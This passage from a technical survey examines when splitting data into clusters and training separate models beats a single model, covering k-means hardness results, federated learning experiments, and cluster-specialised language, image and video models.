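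K-means itself remains NP-hard, because the proof of its hardness doesn't rely on ETH. The new algorithm also doesn't help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is just exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A weaker assumption can replace ETH in many proofs. Almost ETH holds that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−β)) steps, for any constant β above zero. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, because its exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−β) for every such β. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved that Almost ETH is equivalent to a hypothesis from 1990, and that many ETH-based bounds hold under Almost ETH with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, ETH ruled out solving vertex cover on n vertices in 2^(o(n)) steps, where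 o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n, while Almost ETH rules out 2^(n^(1−β)) steps.

*Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (Karthik and Minzer, 2026) uses the weaker assumption to recover a bound that had failed for another reason. The fastest known algorithms that guarantee a k-means objective within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum in any number of dimensions take about 2^(k/ε) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent and the time to read the data. With ten clusters and ε = 0.1, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

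Earlier in the year, *Near-Optimal Bounds for Parameterized Euclidean k-means* (2026) argued that algorithms can't do much better, assuming that a covering problem is hard on highly connected graphs. Karthik and Minzer report that ChatGPT disproved this assumption while they were trying to derive it from more standard ones. An existing polynomial-time algorithm solves the covering problem in the cases the proof needed.

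The museum construction can't easily replace that proof, because it needs a cluster for every guard, so k grows in proportion to the data. To use fewer clusters, the earlier paper gave each junction one of k colours at random and added coordinates for the colours. One cluster can then hold all the corridors watched from junctions of the same colour. But some clusters are compact only because their corridors share many junctions, and no small set of guards corresponds to them. The assumption about highly connected graphs excluded such clusters. Karthik and Minzer exclude them with colourings in which, for example, no junction has more than three neighbours of the same colour, and they extend the argument to corridors with more than two ends.

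They conclude that under Almost ETH, for any constant β above zero, no algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum in 2^((k/ε)^(1−β)) steps times a power of the data size. This holds if k is somewhat larger than 1/ε and the number of points is somewhat larger than k/ε. The bound almost matches the running times of known algorithms, so doubling k or halving ε should roughly square the exponential part.

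The result also implies that, for a wide range of dimensions, the running time of any exact algorithm must have an exponent of n close to k√d or larger. The algorithm by Inaba, Katoh and Imai has an exponent of kd + 1. With 50 clusters and 100 coordinates, the lower limit is about 500 and their algorithm's exponent is 5,001, so a much faster exact algorithm may be possible.

### Low cost, high loss

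Even if we could always find the best k-means clusters, the models trained on them could be no better than a universal model. For example, suppose each of the four users has an embedding with two coordinates.

| User | Embedding | Correct slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (10, 1) | 1 |
| Ben | (−10, 1) | 1 |
| Carla | (10, −1) | −1 |
| Dan | (−10, −1) | −1 |

K-means with two clusters puts Ana with Carla and Ben with Dan. Everyone is then at distance 1 from a centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4. This is one of the useless pairings, with the same loss of 2.5 as one model for everyone. Pairing Ana with Ben and Carla with Dan brings the loss to zero, but its sum of squared distances is 400, which is 100 times the minimum. If we replace the 10s with 1,000s, it is a million times the minimum. An algorithm that gets closer to the k-means minimum would therefore be more likely to choose the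 useless pairing.

Two partitions can also have almost the same k-means cost and very different losses. If we replace the 10s with 1.01, the useless partition still has cost 4 and the right one has cost 4.08. An algorithm that guarantees a cost within 2.5% of the minimum could return either.

K-means cost does limit the loss if clients with similar embeddings always need similar models. Let x_i be the embedding of client i and w_i its best coefficients, and suppose that |w_i − w_j| is at most L|x_i − x_j| for every pair of clients. For a cluster of m clients with average embedding x̄ and average coefficients w̄,

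$$\sum_i|w_i-\bar w|^2=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}|w_i-w_j|^2\le\frac{L^2}{2m}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|^2=L^2\sum_i|x_i-\bar x|^2$$

The right side is L² times the cluster's k-means cost. In a linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, the left side is the clients' total excess error when they share the coefficients w̄. The average excess error is therefore at most L² times the total k-means cost divided by the number of clients.

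The bound depends on the partition's cost, not on how close that cost is to the minimum. The four users satisfy the condition with L = 1. Their squared inputs average 2.5 instead of 1, so the bound for the lowest-cost partition is 2.5 × 4/4 = 2.5, which is exactly its loss. If two clients have the same embedding but need different models, no value of L satisfies the condition and the bound doesn't apply.

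## Evidence from users and devices

Training one model per group of clients usually works better than giving every client the same model unchanged. However, fine-tuning a copy of that single model on each client's own labelled data often works better than grouping. Per-group models have a clearer advantage for new clients that have no labels to fine-tune on.

### Four groups with opposite tastes

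In *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) compared the two approaches on reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use these models to train chatbots.

Kim simulated 40 users. A language model wrote two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. For half the prompts, one answer was at an elementary level and the other at PhD level. For the rest, one answer was humorous and the other was serious. Each user received 650 pairs of each kind. The users formed four groups of ten, and each group preferred a different combination of level and tone.

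This is pure concept shift. Half the users prefer each style, and nothing in a prompt or its answers shows whose preference the model should predict, so any single model is right only about half the time on average.

Training ran for 200 federated rounds, with five random users in each. The clustered version kept several models and, every 20 rounds, assigned each user to the one with the lowest loss on that user's validation data, much as IFCA does. It recovered the groups exactly with four models, merged different groups with three, and split some groups with five.

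Every user then fine-tuned the model they had received. Before fine-tuning, the single model averaged about 50%. It scored above 60% for the two groups that liked humour and below 40% for the other two, so it apparently favoured humorous answers. The four cluster models were better in every group. But after about ten fine-tuning steps, the single model outperformed them in all four groups, and its lead generally grew up to 80 steps. At 16 comparisons per step, ten steps use 160 of a user's roughly 1,200 training comparisons.

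These results all concern new data from known clients. The test sets were small, with 40 or 50 comparisons per user (the dissertation gives both numbers), so a gap of a point or two within one group could be due to chance. However, the single model also did better when Kim made the groups unequal, with 5, 15, 15 and 5 users.

### Why the single model caught up

Kim's explanation is that one model trained on everybody's data is a better starting point than several models each trained on part of it. That makes sense here because the groups disagreed only about which style they liked. Data from all 40 users can help a model recognise humour or PhD-level writing, and a few comparisons from an individual user then show which style to favour for that user.

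The comparison wasn't quite even, though. The five users in each round were spread over four models, so each model received updates from 1.25 users on average. The published formula then moved each model only about 1/32 of the way towards those updates, whereas the single model moved all the way. The formula keeps a few users from distorting a model, but 180 such rounds amount to roughly six rounds of ordinary averaging. This may be why the cluster models started only modestly ahead of a model that was right half the time, even though the groups were correct.

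Another version avoided this problem by fixing the true groups in advance and averaging normally. Each group trained for 50 rounds instead of 200, so that each user did about as much work as in training the single model. The group models were the most accurate before fine-tuning, but the single model still overtook them after a little fine-tuning, so slow updates can't explain the whole result.

Training the single model on data pooled on one server produced a worse starting point than federated training. For the simulated users, it was even worse than starting from an untrained reward model. Kim suggests that a batch of examples with opposing preferences gives the model inconsistent guidance. In federated training, each user's copy adapts to one set of preferences before the server averages the copies.

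The results fit this explanation. With one local step per round, the two methods did about equally well, and the federated model's advantage grew as Kim raised the number of steps to 30. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motley*, point out that federated averaging resembles Reptile, a method for finding starting models that adapt quickly. Kim's result may therefore not hold for a single model trained on pooled data in the ordinary way.

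Kim repeated the experiment using 144,502 comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 34 real people. The single model performed best at every stage, even before fine-tuning. It also beat a version that grouped people whose separately trained models made similar predictions. The break-even rule would predict this if the annotators mostly agreed about what makes a good summary.

### Fine-tuning for held-out users

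Kim's users had all taken part in training, whereas Wu and colleagues compared clustering with fine-tuning on held-out clients. They used four data sets already divided by user, and split each held-out client's labelled data in half. They gave both methods the same first half, either to fine-tune a single model or to choose among the models that HypCluster had trained, and measured accuracy on the second half.

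| Task | Clients | Average examples per client | Fine-tuning had the best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten characters | 3,400 | 198 | Yes |
| Predicting the next word on Stack Overflow | about 380,000 | 397 | Yes |
| Recognising landmarks in photographs | 1,262 | 130 | Yes |
| Predicting the next word in English and Spanish TED talks | 4,184 | 113 | No |

Fine-tuning didn't need much data. In the landmark task, half the data was available for it, about 65 photographs per client. The handwriting task resembles the one in which HypCluster had beaten a single model without fine-tuning. The TED talks task, the exception, is the one where clients fall into two obvious groups.

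Fine-tuning may have benefited from random splits, since a client's habits can change over time. Wu and colleagues checked for this only on Stack Overflow, where the posts were dated, by fine-tuning on older posts and testing on newer ones. Fine-tuning still performed better. They also warn that personalisation settings are hard to choose, so a developer might not match these results on the first try.

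Other benchmarks gave similar results. Matsuda, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Personalized Federated Learning*, found that no method was best in all cases, and that ordinary federated learning with fine-tuning often beat methods designed for personalisation. They also found that accuracy was often higher when clients differed more. This is because a client with only a few classes has an easier task, and a personalised model can ignore the other classes.

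Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers divide the same data differently. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *pFL-Bench*, cite a handwriting data set that one paper split among 205 clients and another among 539. Their benchmark fixes the division for 12 data sets and covers more than 20 method variants, including HypCluster and fine-tuning. It also keeps 20% of the clients out of training and tests the methods on them, which they say no earlier benchmark supported.

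### New clients without labels

A new client without labels cannot fine-tune a model or compare losses. Fenoglio and colleagues designed FLUX to handle this case. The shared network turns each of the client's examples into a list of internal features, which a projection reduces to ten numbers. All clients must use the same projection for their numbers to be comparable, so they compute it from the same 200 random points rather than from any client's data.

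Each client then records the mean and spread of the ten numbers, once for all its examples and once for each class. With ten classes, this makes 220 numbers, less than 0.4% of the size of the network. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance, and a client far from all the others gets its own cluster. For a new client, the server compares only the 20 numbers that don't depend on labels.

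Most of the experiments used constructed groups. Some clients had rotated or coloured images, some had only certain classes, some had swapped labels, and some had images of a given class that looked different from other clients' images of that class. The table shows average accuracy over these four kinds of shift, each at eight levels of severity. The APFL method gives each client a partly personal model.

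| Images | Known clients: single model | Known clients: APFL | Known clients: FLUX | New clients: single model | New clients: APFL | New clients: FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.9% | 95.5% | 92.5% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65.5% | 81.9% | 79.4% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.9% | 44.7% | 38.6% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.8% | 44.2% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 41.3% |

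APFL beat FLUX on all four image datasets for known clients, but for new clients without labels, FLUX beat APFL by 2 to 12 percentage points and the single model by 3 to 12. FLUX's success is therefore consistent with the evidence for fine-tuning, which comes from clients with labels.

The models had little training, however. On CIFAR-10 they trained for only ten rounds, and the single model's accuracy for new clients was 32%, compared with about 85% for Yuan and colleagues' central model on the ordinary images. Clients with similar data tend to train a model faster, so longer training might reduce FLUX's lead.

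FLUX also scaled well to more clients. On MNIST, its accuracy for new clients stayed above 84% as the number of training clients rose from 5 to 100, while the accuracy of APFL, the closest competitor, fell to just over 70%. FLUX took about as long to train as a single model. The fastest of the other clustering methods took more than four times as long, and FedDrift took more than 300 times as long.

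### Clients whose data changes

FLUX forms its clusters once, so they can go out of date. *FIELDING* (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when clients' data changes during training. In its main example, each of 302 clients held satellite images of one zone of the Earth and kept receiving newer ones. The task was to recognise land use, such as an airport or a crop field.

One obvious remedy, moving clients to new clusters one at a time, failed after a large change and left the clusters more mixed than the whole set of clients. Another, reclustering all clients after every change, produced the most uniform clusters, but accuracy fluctuated and was sometimes 5% lower than with the researchers' own method.

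Their method, Fielding, combines the two. Each client sends the server the frequency of each label in its data. When these frequencies change, the server moves the client to the nearest cluster. If this shifts any cluster's centre by more than a third of the average distance between centres, the server reclusters all the clients with k-means, choosing the number of clusters that gives the highest silhouette score. Clients that aren't currently training also report their changes. Including these clients raised accuracy by 1.5% to 4% in most rounds.

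In tests on known clients, Fielding's final accuracy was 5.9 percentage points higher than a single model's on the satellite images, and 1.9 and 3.4 points higher on two collections of driving videos with just over 200 clients each. Two older clustering methods gained at most 0.9 points over the single model in the same tests.

Fielding's gains don't contradict Kim's or Wu's results, because the baselines didn't include a single model that each client fine-tunes. Some of the gains may also be possible without training a separate model for each cluster. The clusters are based on label frequencies, so part of the improvement could come from each model learning which labels are common in its cluster. The clients already report these frequencies, so the server could use them to correct a single model's answers with Bayes' rule. The researchers didn't test this either.

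### Clusters that are too small

Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025), in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, cluster clients only once, as early in training as possible. After each round, the server measures the angle between each pair of clients' model updates, because clients with similar data tend to produce updates that point in similar directions. The first time the angles increase overall from one round to the next, the server uses them to group the clients.

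The researchers built 40 scenarios from five image collections, with 15 or 30 clients in groups that had different classes or different proportions of the same classes. They scored each method by the adjusted Rand index, averaged over the first 50 rounds, so a method that finds the right groups after two rounds scores 0.96. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters, scored about 0.95 on the two simplest collections and about 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Affinity propagation, another clustering algorithm, often produced too many small clusters and mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.5.

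Purity is a poor measure of a partition because a cluster with one client is always pure. On CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, an older hierarchical method scored 0.60 for homogeneity, which measures whether each cluster contains clients from only one true group, but its Rand score was 0. We would expect these scores if the method gave each client its own cluster after 20 of the 50 rounds.

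Grouping clients correctly substantially improved performance on new data from the same clients. Clusters with one or very few clients did poorly because they often had too little data to train a good model.

The researchers set HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to 20% of the clients to keep it from forming tiny clusters. That works when the true groups are large, but a group with 10% of the clients would be too small to get its own model, however different its data was.

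### Wearable sensors

People walk, climb and sit in slightly different ways, so activity recognition is a natural test for personal models. *FedAvg for HAR* (De Luna, Peretti et al., 2026) used recordings of 15 people doing eight activities while wearing accelerometers on seven parts of the body. The researchers treated each person as a client and did not form clusters. They trained on 80% of each person's data and tested on the rest.

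A centrally trained model reached 89% accuracy on everyone's combined test data, and a federated model reached 81%. After each person fine-tuned the federated model, it was more than 80% accurate on that person's data but only 55% to 70% accurate on the combined data. Models trained on one person's data alone were the least accurate on the combined data, at 30% to 60%, but were more accurate than the central model on that person's data.

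Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that a client will need later. In a second experiment, the researchers removed one activity from each person's data, varying the activity between people, and tested whether the models could recognise it. For all 15 people, the federated model recognised the missing activity better than the person's fine-tuned model. Guo and colleagues saw a similar loss when they tested personalised image models on classes that were rare in a client's own data. De Luna and colleagues suggest that a device could keep the shared model alongside the fine-tuned one to spot unusual activities.

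A model shared by a group of similar people could be a compromise, because other members may supply activities missing from one person's data. Cai and colleagues list two systems, ClusterFL and FedCHAR, that group clients this way to make activity recognition more stable and personal. The experiment by De Luna and colleagues can't show whether such a model would help.

The test also can't show how any of the models would work for a new person, since all 15 people in it had supplied training data. Even for them, the results may be too optimistic. Most activities lasted about ten minutes per person, and the training and test data came from the same recordings, so the two may be very similar.

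### From constructed groups to natural ones

Wu and colleagues criticise the common practice of designing a method to look for clusters and then testing it on data constructed to contain exactly such clusters. They accept this as a sanity check but not as evidence that the method helps in real applications.

Results from methods tested on both kinds of data support their concern. The table shows each clustering method's accuracy gain, in percentage points, over a single model that clients did not fine-tune.

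| Method | Constructed groups | Natural differences |
|---|---|---|
| IFCA | 5.6 to 7.5 (rotated digits) | 1.0 (handwriting), −2.6 (Shakespeare) |
| Fielding | 17.9 to 26.1 (changing sets of classes) | 1.9 to 5.9 (satellite images and driving videos) |
| FLUX, new clients | 3.3 to 12.4 (four kinds of shift) | 2.1 (photographs, products, clip art and other art) |

Apart from the different data, the main reason for the gap is probably that constructed groups are unusually distinct. Every client in a group has the same rotation or the same swapped labels, with no intermediate cases. In Fielding's constructed test, each of 5,078 clients received its photographs a few classes at a time, so its label frequencies changed abruptly. Real users differ in many small ways that may not divide them into groups.

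Natural differences can still be large enough for clustering to help. When the satellite clients had all their images from the start, Fielding's gain rose to 9.2 points. Land use varies widely by region, so these clients have very different label frequencies.

The largest gain on unaltered data came from chest X-rays. Fenoglio and colleagues divided them by whether they showed the chest from the front or the side and, in harder versions, also by the patient's age and sex. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model 100, FLUX scored 78.6 for new clients and the single model 56.1, barely better than guessing. The clients were simulated, not real hospitals. A network can easily distinguish front from side views, so one well-trained model should handle both. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the single model trained poorly in its 20 rounds.

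In *Federated brain tumor segmentation*, Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien (2024) used about 1,200 brain scans from 23 real hospitals and other clinical institutions to train models to outline tumours. They compared single models for all institutions, a personalised model for each institution, and models for clusters of institutions. Ordinary federated averaging already performed very well, and some methods of each type were slightly better.

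## Evidence from images and text

Web pages and photographs often come without a record of who supplied them, so developers have to group examples rather than clients. In tests using the same amount of training compute, separate models for clusters of examples have outperformed a single model at predicting text and generating images. They did less well on practical language tasks. In image classification, networks that share most of their weights often outperform fully separate ones.

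### One language model per cluster of documents

C-BTM, short for Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge, is a method for training separate language models on groups of similar documents. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, developed it partly for a practical reason. Training one large language model can take thousands of processors that exchange results at every step, whereas models for different clusters can train without any contact. The method has four steps:

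1. Describe each document by the words it contains, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and compress the description to 100 numbers. Then divide the documents into k clusters.
2. Make k copies of a language model that has already had general training.
3. Train each copy, called an expert, on the documents of one cluster.
4. For new text, combine the predictions of the experts whose clusters are closest to it.

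The clustering uses a balanced form of k-means, which requires every cluster to have the same number of documents while it places the centres. For example, if we divide points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 into two clusters, ordinary k-means leaves 10 on its own, but balanced k-means has to put 2 with 10. This makes the clusters less compact, but no expert is short of data. Balancing made little difference with eight clusters, but with 32, the experts did consistently worse without it.

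To predict the next word, the system embeds the text so far as a vector h and measures its distance to each cluster centre c_j. Expert j then gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|h-c_j|^2}{T}\right)$$

and the system averages the experts' predicted probabilities using these weights. The temperature T controls how strongly the nearest experts dominate. If two centres are at squared distances of 0.5 and 0.7, the nearer expert gets 88% of the weight at T = 0.1 but only 55% at T = 1. The system can also save computation by running only the nearest one or few experts.

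Gururangan and colleagues started from OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it further on web pages or academic papers. Each of k experts saw 1/k of the text, so training them all took as much computation as training a single model on all of it. They measured perplexity on 200 held-out documents. A perplexity of 13 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words or word pieces. The table shows the results for web pages after training on 84 billion word pieces, with T = 0.1.

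| Clusters | Nearest expert only | Nearest two experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single model) | 13.82 | | |
| 2 | 13.64 | 13.50 | 13.50 |
| 8 | 13.64 | 13.27 | 13.24 |
| 32 | 13.55 | 13.16 | 13.01 |

Separate models did better even when the system ran only one of them. But with 32 clusters, running one model gave only a third of the improvement. The rest came from combining several models, which takes more computation per prediction.

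Averaging several models often helps regardless of what data they were trained on, so the researchers also trained experts on random clusters. These experts did worse than the single model, and adding more clusters made the results worse still. With 32 real clusters, using all the experts at T = 1, which spreads the weight widely among them, raised perplexity to 15.04. The benefit therefore depends on having specialised experts and choosing the relevant ones.

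The best number of clusters rose with the amount of training data, as expected from the trade-off between conflict and estimation error. At 168 billion word pieces, the largest amount tested, 16 clusters were best for both web pages and academic papers. With more clusters than the best number, each expert had too little data, although even 128 clusters did better than one. Part of this pattern could come from the training procedure, because larger runs processed more text per step instead of taking more steps.

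Better word prediction did not always help with other tasks. In one test, each model received eight solved examples of a text classification task and then classified new ones. Over six tasks, the single model averaged 66.2%. The nearest of 16 experts averaged 65.4% and did worse than the single model on four of the six. Using the nearest four experts raised the average to 68.8%.

Routing may have been the problem, because a single expert averaged 68.1% when the system chose it by its accuracy on the solved examples instead of by the words in the text. This method resembles the lowest-loss rule for clients, and it also requires running every expert before choosing one.

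Gururangan and colleagues also compared clusters with known sources on a mix of eight collections, including Wikipedia, books and Reddit comments. Perplexity was 8.3 with eight clusters, 8.4 with one expert per source and 8.5 with a single model. These differences are small, but they suggest that lacking source labels did not hurt performance.

### One small adapter per cluster

Storing a whole language model for each cluster takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the original model and training a small set of corrections to its weights, called an adapter. In *SemiAdapt-Instruct*, McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for a 7.2-billion-parameter language model. Each adapter had 13.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size.

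The data consisted of about 509,000 instructions with answers, from eight public collections covering programming, medicine, finance and other subjects. The researchers used 17 clusters for k-means because the elbow method gave that number and it had the highest silhouette score of the values from 14 to 20. But that score was only 0.029, which means that an instruction was on average about 3% closer to the other members of its own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster, so the clusters had no clear gaps between them.

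McGiff and colleagues argue from a routing accuracy of 95.0% that the clusters were good despite the low score, but this accuracy only measures how well the routing rule reproduces the clustering. They sent each test instruction to the adapter for the nearest cluster centre and counted the choice as right if it matched the cluster that k-means had assigned. K-means also assigns points to the nearest centre, so the accuracy would be high even if the clusters were arbitrary slices of a single cloud of points.

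The researchers tried two other ways of finding domains. BERTopic, a topic-modelling program, produced 107 topics, which they also merged into 24. The third method used a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, to choose which of those 24 topics best described each instruction. The table compares the adapters with one adapter trained on all the data. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how much of a reference answer's wording a model reproduces. Each row uses different test samples, so scores are comparable only within a row.

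| Domains | ROUGE-L: routed adapters | ROUGE-L: single adapter | Judge preferred the domain adapters | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 17 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 48.8% | 95.0% |
| BERTopic, 107 | 0.432 | 0.444 | 48.5% | 85.9% |
| BERTopic, 24 | 0.437 | 0.441 | 43.0% | 78.6% |
| Sentence implication, 24 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 41.0% | 64.4% |

Only the k-means adapters scored higher than the single adapter, by 0.003, and the language model GPT-4o, used as a judge, showed no clear preference between them. The separate adapters beat a version of the model with all its weights trained, but so did the single adapter, so that gain came from using adapters rather than from splitting the data.

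*AutoAdapt*, by the same team, adds tests on 14 standard benchmarks. Overall, the k-means and sentence-implication adapters were statistically indistinguishable from the single adapter, and the BERTopic adapters were slightly worse. All three sets beat the single adapter by 0.7 to 5.2 percentage points on mathematical word problems, database queries and medical exam questions. Most of these benchmarks used 1,000 questions, so a difference of up to about four points could be due to chance.

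The largest consistent loss, which was more than chance, was on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another. The three sets of adapters scored 7.8 to 13.7 points below the single adapter. The researchers suggest that clustering by topic spreads the examples of a skill that applies to every topic across clusters. The clusters of web pages that Wettig and colleagues studied were also biased toward topic, which they captured much better than format.

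Separate adapters do have an advantage when new data arrives, because the developer can retrain just one of them. The team added programming examples and retrained only the adapter for algorithms and coding. The judge preferred the updated version to the old single adapter, which had not seen the new examples, by 119 to 50. It preferred the updated version to a single adapter retrained on all the data by only 85 to 76, a margin that could easily be chance. Retraining one adapter therefore gave about the same quality as retraining on everything, with much less training.

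### Image and video generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. McAllister, Tancik and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Diffusion Models*, showed that this task divides neatly between clusters. For a noisy image x, let u(x) be the best direction in which to change it, averaged over all the training images it might have come from. If u_k(x) is the same average over the images in cluster k, then

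$$u(x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,u_k(x)$$

P(k | x) is the probability that the noisy image came from cluster k. Weighting the experts by this probability gives a formula with the same form as the one for the best universal predictor, so perfect experts with perfect weights would generate the same images as a perfect single model. Any advantage of the experts must come from limited capacity, imperfect training or imperfect weights.

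The researchers clustered images using the embeddings of DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They trained one expert per cluster and a small router to estimate P(k | x) from noisy images. With eight experts, total training computation was the same as for a single model. The table shows two versions of the Fréchet distance (FID), which compare the features of generated and real images but use different networks to compute them. Lower values are better.

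| System | Computation per step (billions of operations) | FID | CLIP version of FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 308 | 12.81 | 5.58 |
| Most likely expert | 334 | 9.84 | 5.48 |
| Two most likely experts | 642 | 10.31 | 5.74 |
| All eight experts | 2,490 | 10.52 | 5.83 |

Unlike the language models, the image generators did best with only one expert at each step, so ensembling can't explain their gain over the single model. The size of the gain depends on how distance is measured. Using only the most likely expert gave a distance 23% lower than the single model's in the first version of the measure, but only 2% lower in the CLIP version. In the CLIP version, using all eight experts together did worse than the single model.

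Later papers use the same approach. *Paris* (2025) describes an image generator whose experts were trained in complete isolation and whose weights are published. *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) lets the experts train with different objectives by converting their predictions to a common form.

*Paris 2.0* (Rouzbayani, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video. The study compared three experts of 11 billion parameters each with a single 11-billion-parameter model, using the same data and total training computation. On 2,048 held-out clips, the experts lowered the Fréchet video distance from 561 to 279. Scores for how well the videos matched their prompts rose by 7%, and scores for visual appeal rose by 3%.

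The evidence that the experts had specialised is weaker. One expert matched prompts from its own cluster better than general prompts (0.218 versus 0.178), but the general prompts may have been harder. A better test would give the same prompts to different experts. Gururangan and colleagues did this with their language models, testing them on each other's clusters, and found that each did best on its own.

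### Nine networks against one

Image classifiers show more clearly which domains do worse when they share a model. The table gives the full results of the 2020 experiment in which Deecke and colleagues compared nine separate networks with a joint network, with and without adapters. All the networks started from one trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs.

| Collection | Share of data | Separate networks | Joint network | Joint network with adapters |
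|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 40.6% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 15.6% | 78.0% | 70.7% | 78.2% |
| Traffic signs | 12.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten symbols | 10.0% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| Pedestrians | 9.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Aircraft | 5.2% | 39.5% | 31.4% | 38.3% |
| Flowers | 3.0% | 65.2% | 60.4% | 69.8% |
| Textures | 2.8% | 38.2% | 33.7% | 40.6% |
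| Human actions | 1.6% | 73.0% | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| Weighted average | | 87.0% | 84.7% | 86.5% |

The four smallest collections lost between 4.5 and 14.7 points in the joint network. Size only partly explains the losses, because CIFAR-100, the second-largest collection, lost 7.3 points, while the pedestrian collection lost only 0.5.

The comparison favours the separate networks in one respect. Each image was, in effect, routed to the correct network, which selected only among its own collection's labels, whereas the joint network could misclassify a photograph as a house number.

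The network with adapters kept the original filters fixed and learned small corrections to each layer:

$$x+f_0(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k(x)\,V_k(x)$$

Here x is the input to the layer, f₀ is the fixed filter and each V_k is a small correction. The gates g_k(x) set how much of each correction to use for this image, and they add up to 1. Two images can therefore share corrections in one layer and use different ones in the next, without anyone assigning them to a domain.

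With two corrections per layer, this network closed most of the gap in average accuracy and beat the separate networks on three collections. Some of the improvement had nothing to do with domains, because a single correction, the same for every image, already raised average accuracy to 85.7%, about halfway from the joint network to the version with two. Freezing the original filters probably prevented overfitting on the small collections.

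### Are the labelled domains the right ones?

Domain labels may not be the best way to divide the data, even when they exist. *Visual Representation Learning over Latent Domains* (Deecke, Hospedales and Bilen, 2022) tested this on two image collections with both object and style labels, PACS and Office-Home, the latter containing art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The gates in this version could switch corrections off completely.

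| System | Parameters | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each labelled domain | 24.8 million | 74.3% | 93.9% |
| Joint network | 6.2 million | 69.5% | 92.7% |
| Deeper joint network | 14.0 million | 71.7% | 93.4% |
| One correction per labelled domain | 8.8 million | 70.7% | 91.9% |
| One correction per k-means cluster | 8.8 million | not tested | 90.5% |
| One correction shared by all images | 6.9 million | 74.7% | 93.4% |
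| Four corrections with gates | 9.0 million | 77.4% | 94.8% |

Separate networks beat the joint ones, but the network with gates did best on both collections, with about a third as many parameters as the separate networks. Using a correction for each labelled domain was worse than using a single correction for all images, and using one for each k-means cluster was worse still, probably because a fixed partition prevents domains from sharing what they have in common. On PACS, for example, the gates treated paintings and photographs similarly but treated sketches differently.

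The domains a network finds can also differ from the labelled ones. In *HMOE*, Qu, Faney and colleagues (2022) trained a network with shared image features and three small classifiers. A second network maps each image to a vector, and classifiers whose own vectors are closer to it get more weight. During training, one penalty gradually pushes each image towards a single classifier, another keeps the groups of images similar in size, and a third makes it hard to recognise the object category from the image's vector. The third penalty serves the same purpose as the category constraints of Hoffman and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues.

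On wildlife photographs labelled by camera location, the inferred groups seemed to reflect lighting rather than location. On Office-Home, they seemed to reflect how busy the background was, and each group mixed images with different style labels. The groups in PACS were closer to the labels, but the method did not separate paintings from photographs when cartoons were left out of training.

The researchers tested the method on domains that were absent from training. Across six image collections, it averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for ordinary training. When the classifiers had to follow the given domain labels, the average was 71.1%. (The paper prints 71.7%, but the six scores average 71.1%, which also fits the method's rank.)

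This is modest evidence that inferred domains can be better than labelled ones. Almost two-thirds of the gain over ordinary training came from the wildlife photographs, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 52.5%. The version with given labels also lacked the penalty on category information, which improved accuracy on three of the four collections where the researchers tested it.

### More parameters in total

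Separate models usually have more parameters in total, which could explain their gains. Thirty-two language models have 32 times as many parameters as one, even if the system runs only one at a time. Gururangan and colleagues point out that inactive parameters add little computation to training. That makes the comparison fair for a developer with plenty of memory, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from dividing the data or from the additional parameters.

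With equal training computation and one expert active, 32 language models still lowered perplexity by 2%, and eight image generators lowered the Fréchet distance by 2% or 23%, depending on the version. Neither comparison matched the total number of parameters. The 17 adapters had 17 times as many trainable parameters as the single adapter but showed no clear gain.

Rouzbayani and colleagues argue that parameter count does not explain the gains, because in their earlier work running all the experts gave worse results than running a few. But that finding shows only that irrelevant experts can hurt results. A system that runs one expert at a time can still benefit from having several to choose from. McAllister and colleagues attribute their gain to the additional parameters.

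It would be more informative to compare the separate models with a single network that stores as many parameters and also uses only some of them for each input. Gururangan and colleagues tried such a network, a mixture of experts, which learns to send each word piece to two of 32 internal blocks. It beat 16 separate models after a little training, but with more training it did worse than even the ordinary single model and became unstable. The result may therefore reflect a failed training run more than the limits of such networks.

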